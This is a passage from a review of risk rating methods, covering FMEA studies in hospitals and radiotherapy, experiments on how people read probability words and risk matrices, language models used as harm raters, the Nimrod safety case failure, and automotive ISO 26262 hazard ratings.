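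The teams' rankings did not agree much better than their numbers, so the disagreement remains even if the second team was simply stricter and only the order matters. No failure was in both teams' top five. Across the 17 shared failures, the rank correlation between their numbers is about 0.4 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship), and with so few failures, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The first team ranked the unwritten prescription fourth of the 17, and the second ranked it last.

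Detectability widened the gap. The second team's total was more than three times the first team's, but Shebl found that leaving out detectability cut the ratio to about 1.7. Team membership may also have mattered. The second team had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its map, while the first had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step.

The disagreement can be very large even when someone has tried to prevent it, though two teams in one trust are too few to show how large it usually is. Shebl concludes that the results depend on the particular group's knowledge and perceptions, which makes it impossible to tell where a hospital should spend its money. She still thinks the method helps staff from different professions understand a process together.

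### Checking the ratings against other evidence

The 2012 study used four kinds of evidence to test whether the same two analyses were valid. The first kind favored their validity. One of the researchers spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and two days in the laboratories, and saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped.

The researchers then asked 56 other health professionals to comment on the failures, and three replied. One consultant said that the first team had missed important failures, such as not checking allergies properly. According to the fuller account in the thesis, the same consultant said that the most common failing is interpreting a drug level without knowing when staff gave the dose and took the blood. Even a few replies can show that a list is incomplete.

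For the third test, Shebl and colleagues searched three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 relevant ones. Thirteen matched failures on the teams' lists. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports, which neither team had listed. Both teams had listed causes that could lead to an omitted dose, such as the drug being out of stock, so the mismatch was partly due to how they described the failures. The ratings also differed. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month and rated their severity mostly from 5 to 7. The staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year, and recorded minor harm or none.

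The reports can't show whether the teams exaggerated. The researchers cite a study in which voluntary reporting picked up only 1% of prescribing errors. At that rate, a failure that happens every month would be reported about once in eight years. The severity ratings also measured different things, since the reports recorded what had happened to a patient, while the teams were imagining what might. The omitted doses that the teams missed are better evidence of a fault in their analysis, because even a very incomplete set of reports can prove that a failure happens.

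The fourth test checked the arithmetic, which failed. Shebl and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep the meetings and the process maps, but see no need to turn possible failures into numbers. They worry that teams come to treat a lower risk priority number (RPN) as the goal and lose sight of the patients.

### When everyone in the room agrees

Both antibiotic teams reached their scores by consensus, which is common in FMEA. One team agreed on 12 for the wrong-patient failure and the other agreed on 168. A consensus score doesn't show whether seven people thought of the same number independently or one confident consultant persuaded the other six.

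Measuring agreement requires people to rate the failures separately before they talk, and someone to keep those first ratings. Teams often throw them away. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, for example, two physicists rated the failures independently, but the team then discussed the differences until it agreed, without formally recording them. Averaging can also hide disagreement. In one group in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest RPN from any single rater was 320, while the group's highest average was 207.

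Studies that do report agreement have mixed results. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* uses kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. For the riskiest processes in one department, kappa was 0.63 for detectability and 0.53 for severity but only 0.14 for occurrence, so the staff agreed moderately on how bad a failure would be but very little on how often it happened. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, the RPNs of physicists and therapists differed significantly for only 12% of failures. However, the absence of a significant difference is a weaker finding than agreement, especially with few raters.

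Discussion can improve ratings. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, physicists from several institutions found that they had been interpreting the same failures differently. After they rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios, their scores varied less. They could see this improvement only because they had kept the individual scores.

Even a score that raters have carefully agreed on may be unrelated to what gets fixed. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 safety problems that staff in New Zealand hospitals had found during practice emergencies. Five researchers rated each problem's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and settled disagreements by discussion. After three months, hospitals had fixed 26% of the moderate risks, 30% of the high ones and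 32% of the extreme ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. Hospitals fixed 48% of equipment problems but only 12% of teamwork problems, so the type of problem mattered much more than its score. This suggests that hospitals, when left to choose for themselves, fix what is easy to fix. The local staff took no part in the scoring, so the study doesn't test whether a score can persuade people.

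### The car industry's replacement

The car industry gave up the RPN in 2019, when its American and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they now look up the combination in a table, which gives an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The main objection to the RPN in the handbook was that it gives all three ratings equal weight, so very different failures can get similar numbers. The table puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must act or record why the existing controls are good enough.

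The table removes the multiplication, along with the gaps and the uneven value of a point. A lookup table can work with ranks that give only an order, because the people who write it decide directly how to treat each group of combinations. It also produces no number that a team could lower to just under a cut-off.

The handbook's table still gives the fatal overdose, rated 10, 2 and 3, a low priority, the same as the stock count, rated 3, 5 and 5. One can argue that a rare failure that staff will probably catch may not need more work, and anyone who disagrees can at least find the cell and dispute it. But with only three levels, many failures will tie, and a team with forty low priorities can't tell from the table which one kills people.

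The table still depends on the same three judgements. If one team thinks the overdose is easy to detect and rates it 3, while another rates it 8, the priority goes from low to high. The physicists who rewrote their scenarios also compared the two methods on a typical course of radiotherapy. Both methods put the same failures at the top, and the RPN flagged some extra ones. The physicists acknowledged that some agreement was inevitable, because both methods started from the same scores. They found the table quicker and clearer, and more stable when the list of failures changed. A failure's action priority doesn't depend on the rest of the list, whereas a team that always works on its top 20% by RPN may drop a failure just because a colleague has added some worse ones.

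### An automated radiotherapy planner

Hospitals have applied FMEA to AI as well. The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, automates two jobs in radiotherapy. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes these as contouring, which means outlining the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and treatment planning. In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (2019), three physicists agreed on ratings for the ways this process could fail. The ten highest RPNs ran from 504 down to 216, and included these:

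| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams aimed at the wrong point because of other markers on the patient | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 |
| Algorithm puts the beam-shaping jaws in the wrong position | 10 | 7 | 6 | 420 |
| Physician approves the plan without a comprehensive review | 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| Algorithm aims the beams at the wrong point | 4 | 9 | 8 | 288 |
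| Scan covers too small an area through human error | 5 | 8 | 7 | 280 |

The list is useful even without the numbers because it covers the people as well as the software. The most interesting entry is the physician's failure to review the plan properly. It has the worst possible ratings for severity and detectability, but ranks below the misplaced jaws because the physicists thought it would be fairly rare. If they had rated its occurrence 5 instead of 3, its RPN would have been 500, almost level with the top entry. The occurrence rating is a guess about how carefully busy doctors will check a machine that is usually right. The ratings for other failures probably depend on this too, since the review is one of the main chances to notice misplaced jaws, but each RPN is calculated as if the failure were independent of the others.

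The table gives one agreed score for each rating, so a reader can't tell whether the three physicists started close together or far apart.

Occurrence is the easiest of the three ratings to replace with data. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic that compared published ratings with its own error records. For inaccurate contours drawn by staff, the published ratings for occurrence and detectability were between 5 and 6, but the clinic's records gave 10 for both because they included every slip, including many that made no difference to the patient. With a severity of about 2, these constant but trivial slips had an RPN of 200, close to the 186 that the published ratings gave for less frequent errors that can cause some harm.

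Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, went further and counted the failures of AI contouring software. They first used 50 head and neck scans with "gold standard" outlines to measure how closely the software normally matched a good outline, using the Dice coefficient (twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes). They then ran the software on 500 patients and compared its outlines with an expert's. If the match for an organ was more than three standard deviations below the normal average, they called it a gross failure and looked for the reason.

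A count like this gives a hospital a real failure rate for its own patients, which discussion alone cannot provide. It doesn't measure how much harm a bad outline would cause or whether a tired physician would notice it. It is also imprecise for rare failures. If a particular failure never appeared in 500 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95% confidence. A department that treats thousands of patients would want to know whether the rate was 1 in 170 or 1 in 100,000.

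## Experiments on how people read risk words and coloured matrices

The two hospital teams could have disagreed for many reasons, from what they knew about the wards to what they thought a 5 meant. Controlled experiments can separate some of these reasons. A rater can misread the words that define a scale and so enter the wrong rank in the matrix. A manager can misread the finished matrix, for example by taking a small step on it for a small change in risk. The matrix's appearance can also change what people choose to fix, even if they have read it correctly. Each of these problems has different evidence and different remedies, though critics often treat them as one.

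### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

The most relevant experiment on probability words used climate reports rather than matrices. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines its probability words in a table, much as a risk matrix defines its likelihood ranks. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers follow that table. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and gave each 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the IPCC intended, and the lowest and highest values it could have meant.

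One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a range of percentages beside each word in the text, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one.

The table helped only a little. With it, the share of answers whose whole range fitted the official definition rose from 6% to 14%. "Very unlikely" officially means less than 10%, but 52% of the readers who had the table still gave a range entirely above 10%. Printing the percentages beside the words worked better. The share of best estimates outside the official range then fell from 53% to 41%.

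| Word | Official meaning | Median reading, words only in the text | Median reading, percentages beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the percentages, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Many readers also got the order of some words wrong (64% without the percentages and 50% with them). This is a problem even for someone who uses a matrix only to rank hazards.

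The figures for the two "unlikely" words may be too high. To balance the set, the researchers rewrote four sentences, and some became double negatives, such as one about it being very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". They found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word, which is somewhat reassuring. But *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools human readings from several studies, puts "very unlikely" at about 12% and "unlikely" at about 20%, far below the 33% in the climate experiment. Its figure for "very likely" is 85%, almost the same as the experiment's. Something about the climate sentences, or readers' own views on the climate, seems to have raised the figures for the "unlikely" words.

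Budescu (2016) reports that the public read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended in every sample he and his colleagues studied. He also reports that printing numbers with the words helped in later work too.

Nobody in these studies was rating hazards, and an engineer trained on a scale may do better than a volunteer who is new to it. But a safety team's task is harder in that it can involve much smaller probabilities. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale is "less than 1%", while "remote" in the 1993 military standard can mean one in a million, and few people have any feel for the difference between that and one in a thousand. Budescu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Patt and Schrag, in which people's reading of a probability word depended on how severe the event was. If raters do the same with a matrix, severity affects both the likelihood rank and the severity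 rank, so it is counted twice in the score.

Ball and Watt (2013) provide some direct evidence on matrices. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that they demonstrated "vastly different evaluations" by different individuals. It concludes that the levels of a matrix need unambiguous definitions, preferably quantitative ones. This conclusion agrees with the climate experiment, as long as the numbers are on the page where people do the rating and not in an appendix.

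Another remedy is to choose words that most people already interpret as intended. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built word lists from data on how people interpret each term. Readers understood these lists better than the official lists of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

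### Crowding in the middle

Raters may also avoid the ends of a scale even when they understand every word on it. Hubbard and Evans (2010), critics of scoring methods, are often cited for the claim that ratings cluster in the middle. If that's true, it makes range compression worse. A team that uses only ranks 2, 3 and 4 has reduced its 5×5 grid to a 3×3 grid, and multiplying those ranks gives only six different scores.

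The evidence that raters avoid the ends of a scale and crowd their scores into the middle is much weaker than the evidence on words. Middling scores don't show this on their own, because the hazards may really be middling. The antibiotic teams mostly rated severity from 5 to 7 out of 10, which could reflect crowding or a process where most mistakes do moderate harm. A proper test would give raters hazards of known size, spread over the whole scale, and see whether the ratings bunch together more than the hazards do. Until someone does this, crowding is plausible enough for a team to look for in its own log, but the evidence is too weak to justify correcting anyone's scores.

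### Reading the finished matrix

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments on whether people understand a risk matrix that someone else has filled in (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). They showed members of the British public one or two flood risks on a 5×5 grid modelled on the UK's National Risk Register, the government's list of emergencies the country might face. Each step up the likelihood scale meant a flood was roughly five times as likely.

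In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the high-risk corner, or only a short paragraph of text. They answered eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required comparing the sizes of changes.

People could read the matrix but were poor at using it to compare risks. With the ordinary matrix, they averaged 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions but only 7.6 out of 18 on the comparisons. People who had only the text averaged 7.2 on the comparisons, and the difference was not statistically significant. People with the logarithmic matrix did outperform the text-only group, averaging 7.75, but only by about half a question.

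The comparisons are hard because steps that look equal on a matrix can reduce likelihood by very different amounts. Suppose each row represents a likelihood five times that of the row below. A flood defence that moves a risk from row 5 to row 4 then removes 125 times as much likelihood as one that moves an equally severe risk from row 2 to row 1.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels on the axes. Half saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told everybody that each level was five times the one before, so the new labels contained no extra information. They also varied whether the definitions stood in a separate key or in the display itself. The average scores on the 18 comparisons were:

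| Labels | Definitions | Ordinary matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | In the display | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | In the display | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4, about 0.7 of a standard deviation (the paper gives the effect size as *f* = 0.41). Part of that gain is trivial, because a few questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read the answer off the new labels. Without those questions, the effect was still substantial, at *f* = 0.34.

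The grid made little difference, and the numbers on the axes mattered far more. With a separate key and the new labels, people who had only text did slightly better than people who had a matrix. Text did worse when the definitions were in the display, but that version was long and left out some of the ranges. Across all the questions, easy and hard, people with either matrix scored about one point out of 24 higher than people with text.

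The new labels also solve part of the multiplication problem. If each step is fivefold on both axes, multiplying two labels gives a number proportional to the risk and puts the cells in the same order as adding the old ranks. But a cell marked 625 × 125 looks far too precise for what may be a guess, and Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could make an assessment seem more exact than it is.

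It's unclear how far these results apply to safety engineers. In the first experiment, the format made no significant difference to people who already had experience with matrices, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect. The displays tested also showed only one or two risks, which is much simpler than a matrix with forty hazards, where a picture would have the best chance of working better than a list.

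### Colours and choices

A matrix can also affect decisions without anyone misreading it. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, summarises randomised experiments on colour by Proto and colleagues (2023). The experiments compared the usual design, where each cell has one colour, with cells split between colours. People's decisions were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another. The most numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, and they are also the most likely to use risk matrices.

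Suppose two hazards are equally severe and a team can treat only one. It can cut the yearly chance of the first from 20% to 4%, which leaves it in a red cell, or cut that of the second from 0.8% to 0.16%, which moves it from yellow to green. The first option prevents 25 times as much expected harm, even though only the second improves a hazard's colour on the matrix.

The leaflet gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it establishes the direction of the bias but not how much money it would misdirect. It recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than to persuade. A colour boundary may influence people more in a real organisation than in an experiment, because it often determines who has to sign. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* notes that organisations often treat red and green as clear-cut rules, although using them as indicators is preferred.

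There is only thin evidence that red simply frightens people, which is a separate idea from this bias. In *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*, 142 people played a game in which they inflated balloons for a reward and lost it if the balloon burst. They burst slightly fewer red balloons than blue ones (5.7 against 6.1, *d* = −0.16). *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of such experiments, found mixed or unclear results for colour and risky choices.

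Sutherland and colleagues also asked people whether a city should reduce the likelihood of a flood or its impact, when either option would lower the risk by one cell on the matrix and cost the same. People chose impact about 55% of the time, and no version of the matrix changed that preference. The preference is not clearly a mistake, since someone may reasonably care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about avoiding an equal amount of expected harm.

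### When a language model does the rating

Researchers now often use language models as raters, mostly to judge how harmful another model's answers are. A model can rate thousands of answers using the same instructions, but its ratings are useful only if they agree with those of competent people, and reported agreement varies a lot.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports the best result among the recent studies. GPT-4o rated how chatbots handled conversations with users who might be suicidal, and across 450 ratings its reliability against the consensus of clinicians was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.87). But it tended to be more lenient than the clinicians about whether a chatbot had guided the user to human help, and harsher about whether the chatbot had checked that the user was safe.

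*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows how much measured agreement depends on the choice of statistic. A model scored the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts judged each dialogue harmful or not. When scores of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures imply that the model and the experts would have agreed on roughly two thirds to four fifths of the dialogues by chance, probably because most of the dialogues were harmful. The comparison also reduces the five-point scale to yes or no, so it can't show whether an expert would give a 4 where the model does.

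Other studies compare models only with each other. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three models rated 1,200 medical answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read like kappa), was 0.48 for the overall risk score. It was 0.71 for the severity of problems with dosage wording but only 0.19 for high-risk medicines, where the rating requires clinical judgement. Even high agreement would be weak evidence that the ratings are valid, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

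Most of this concerns the severity of an answer shown to the model. Filling in a hazard log also requires estimating the likelihood of something that hasn't happened yet. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) comes closer to that task, comparing the risk scores of five models with those of human experts on 18 questions about computer security. One test was whether the models' scores rise and fall with the experts' scores. A model would pass that test perfectly even if it rated every risk one rank too high, so the study also compared the averages.

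Models may also misread probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models turned such words into numbers much as people do, except that prior beliefs about the statement distorted the models' readings far more than people's. A model that considers a hazard far-fetched might therefore read "possible" as a smaller number than the engineer who wrote it intended.

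### A matrix against a plain list

None of these experiments tests whether teams that use a matrix make better decisions in practice than teams that use a plain list of hazards. The European guidance says it is reasonable to expect the structure of a matrix to make assessments more consistent, but does not present this as a measured result. The proposed alternatives have also had little testing. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* says that researchers have not evaluated many of the newer methods in detail, or have tried them only in case studies.

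A trial would not be very hard to design. Researchers could give experienced teams the same system, evidence and budget, and randomly assign half the teams a matrix and the other half a list with a short description of each hazard. If the system were a simulation with known risks, the researchers could calculate how much expected harm each team's choices prevented. They would also need to check whether the matrix teams found more hazards.

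The closest evidence so far comes from the text-only group in the flood experiments, individual members of the public who considered one or two risks and had no real decision to make. On questions that required comparing risks, people given an ordinary matrix labelled 1 to 5 did not reliably do better than people given a paragraph.

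## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

Without such a trial, some of the best evidence on how risk ratings affect real decisions comes from accident investigations, because investigators can trace a rating back to the people who chose it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, did this in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report on the loss of the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the whole Nimrod fleet in 2005.

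### A hot duct in a bay where fuel could pool

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. A "cross-feed" duct carried hot air between the engines so that the crew could shut one down and restart it in flight. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. In about 1989, the manufacturer fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air.

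Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and that the duct had ignited it in the bay. After his report, MOD set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes how fuel escaping from a valve further forward could run back along the outside of the fuselage and re-enter through the joints. If that happened, no part of the aircraft had broken. The second most likely source was a leak from a coupling between two fuel pipes.

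### Three organisations and an unfinished analysis

MOD's regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

The report's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ did. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note that they needed further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The project team accepted the work without reading the reports carefully,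 and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The air force personnel at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

### How the fatal hazard became "tolerable"

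Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, matched the accident. It was open and unclassified at the handover. The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "tolerable".

Such a class comes from a word for severity and a word for probability, much as in the American military standard. Nobody disputed that a fire in that bay could be catastrophic, so the class depended on the probability word. Army Technology reports that Baber, the project team's leader, later said the team had graded the explosion "improbable". He thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action.

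The Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out several claims in the safety case that made a fire look unlikely or easy to contain:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |
| The hot duct is in use only while an engine starts | Crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
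| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
| The bay has fire detection and suppression | It had neither |

The error is hard to excuse because the safety case attributed the leak rate to "in-service data". If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, one leak a fortnight is about one per 400 flying hours, roughly 2,600 times the claimed rate. If the claimed rate applied to each coupling separately, and an aircraft had 400 couplings, the true rate would be only six to seven times higher. But the team would then have had to count the couplings near the duct before it could rate the fire. In either case, most leaks probably occurred somewhere less dangerous, so a fire was far less likely than a leak.

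The mistake about the duct could matter just as much. If engine starts took up 1% of flying time, a rater who believed the safety case would think that leaking fuel could reach a hot duct only 1% of the time. This error alone could make a fire look 100 times less likely than it was.

### Why nobody caught the errors

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as a way to document something they already knew.

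Thirty years without a fire of this kind is limited evidence of safety. Even if the fleet had flown 600,000 hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200,000 flying hours, at 95% confidence, five times the rate that the safety case gave for a leak. The early years were also a poor guide to the later ones, since the permanent refuelling equipment came two decades after the first aircraft, and the air force flew its ageing Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

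The wrong evidence was a separate failure from the belief that the aircraft was safe, because even someone who held that belief could have checked whether the bay had a fire extinguisher. The crews and mechanics at Kinloss were best placed to correct the table's claims, but they could hardly have found the errors on their own, since the full safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

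Pressure of time and money also contributed. Haddon-Cave wrote that BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners, although he also blamed poor planning, and four years doesn't seem impossibly short. The MOD organisation that supported aircraft in service was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. A 1998 report on the Nimrod had warned about shrinking resources and growing demands on an old aircraft, but the warning had too little effect.

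Independent review should have corrected these problems. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. The project team also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Involving three organisations may even have made things worse, since each could assume that another had done the checking.

### Would a better scale have helped?

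A better scale would probably not have helped much. The claim that leaks were "improbable" already came with a number, so readers didn't have to guess what the word meant. Logarithmic bands or added ranks would have given the same reassuring answer, because the information behind the rating was false. The safety case didn't identify overflow from the refuelling valve, the most likely source of the fuel, so the team couldn't have rated that hazard on any scale.

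The number had one advantage over a word alone, because a mechanic shown "once in a million flying hours" could have compared it with the leaks he was repairing and seen that something was wrong. This is a good argument for putting real units in a hazard log, provided that mechanics see the log.

The matrix didn't cause the misjudgement, but it gave the project team an easy way to record an unfinished analysis as an acceptable risk. While H73 was open and unclassified, anyone who read the log carefully could see that the analysis was unfinished. Classing the hazard as "tolerable" removed that warning without adding any knowledge, and if Baber was right about the grading, it also removed the need to act.

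A different rule might have helped more than a different scale. The team could have treated every potentially catastrophic hazard as high-risk until a named person had checked the evidence for a lower rating. That would have been expensive on an old aircraft with many such hazards, and people under enough pressure could still have signed for checks they hadn't done. But they would have had to write a false statement about specific evidence, which is harder to do by accident than choosing "improbable" from a list.

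### Safety work that cannot find danger

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for work that makes people more confident about safety than its findings justify. The term applies only to a specific activity that somebody carried out, that people expected to provide new information about safety, and that left the organisation's beliefs unchanged. It doesn't cover a test that was never run, or one that found a danger which managers then ignored.

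They looked for such activities in the official reports on four other accidents, and used the Nimrod as a supporting example. One of the four suggests that quantifying a risk does not protect against them. Boeing's safety assessment for the electrical system of its 787 airliner put the chance of a battery cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two aircraft had battery failures within the first 52,000 flight hours. The assessment had relied on the battery maker's belief that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to others, and that belief came from a single documented test with a steel nail. The companies and the regulator all reviewed the assessment without catching the problem.

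In another case, officials and consultants held workshops to identify the risks of an Australian home insulation programme. Participants raised concerns about training and workplace safety, but the final risk register omitted them, and the workshops left the officials less aware of the danger than they were at the start. Four people later died while installing insulation.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to this kind of blindness. Several fit the Nimrod closely:

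- The people doing the work already believed in the aircraft's safety.
- They treated the safety case as a matter of compliance.
- They worked apart from the crews and mechanics.
- The fleet was already in service, so a serious finding would have been expensive and embarrassing.

The last of these is a problem for any safety case that a team writes after the design is finished.

The third part of their definition, though, would unfairly count a good test of a safe aircraft as blind, because such a test also leaves everybody's beliefs unchanged. A better criterion is whether the result would have been different if the aircraft had been dangerous. The Nimrod safety case also fails this criterion, since the project team and QinetiQ accepted it with 40% of the hazards open.

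Rae and Alexander present their seven conditions as cautious hypotheses. They chose cases that had ended badly and did not compare them with successful projects, which may have had the same conditions. Their 2017 paper, *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, extends the worry to likelihood estimates in general. Using experts, combining several opinions and following a formal method for collecting them all increase people's confidence in an analysis, whether or not they make it more accurate. Several signatures on a rating of "improbable" can also increase confidence in this way.

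### From safety cases to "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but having MOD write them itself instead of outsourcing them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one case and one risk register, which MOD would keep up to date throughout the aircraft's life. He proposed the name "risk case", because a team that sets out to write a safety case may start by assuming the aircraft is safe. He also wanted the documents to be short, accessible, proportionate and easy to understand.

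These proposals answered a list of faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Some safety cases were so long that they seemed written mainly to justify an invoice. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote them in back offices, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. The safety cases also gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, although sorting hazards by importance is what a risk matrix does best.

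The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014), but rejected the new name, "risk case". Rae and Alexander thought that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, but agreed that a team's language and intentions affect what it finds. Another objection is that a team could write a complacent risk case as easily as a complacent safety case.

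### Bad practice or a bad method?

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and blamed their failures on abuse and lassitude. His Nimrod report supports this view. He found that a team working with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, and the method did not require BAE Systems to leave hazards open or QinetiQ to sign reports it hadn't read. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* similarly concludes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is embedded in engineering and operations, though Risktec is a safety consultancy and has an interest in the method surviving. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* traces the failure to an air force policy from 1987, long before the safety case, but this critique is self-published and is weak evidence on its own.

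Blaming practice rather than the method is less convincing when the same bad practice keeps recurring. Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard about bureaucratic safety cases, outside consultants and auditors who chased paper trails. Even after the reforms, the Military Aviation Authority found that too many safety cases were stores of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it. If a method needs honest contractors, attentive customers and reviewers who are free to say no, its supporters should count that dependence as a drawback.

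However, inquiries are a biased sample. If a safety case persuades an engineer to move a hot duct away from a fuel pipe, there is no fire and no inquiry. Rae and Alexander suggest also studying ordinary projects to see how often safety work significantly changes a design or how people operate it. A low count could mean that the designs were already good, so researchers would also need to plant known faults and see whether the teams find them.

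## Hazard ratings for automated vehicles

Car makers rate hazards early in a design to decide how carefully to build each part, whereas the Nimrod team rated hazards to decide whether it could accept them. Many car makers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. A team using the standard rates each hazard on three scales and looks up the result in a table. The scales are mostly designed for cars with a human driver, so they fit driverless cars badly.

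### Three ranks and a letter

A team pairs a malfunction, such as steering that turns by itself, with a driving situation. It then rates the pair for severity, exposure and controllability:

| Rank | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can avoid it |
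| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
| 4 | | Almost every drive | |

Each scale also has a zero, for example for a malfunction that injures nobody.

Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction happens. The failure rate isn't an input because the result is a requirement to prevent failures. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (the least strict requirements) to D (the strictest). Hazards rated below A are labeled QM, for "quality management", and the standard adds no requirements for them.

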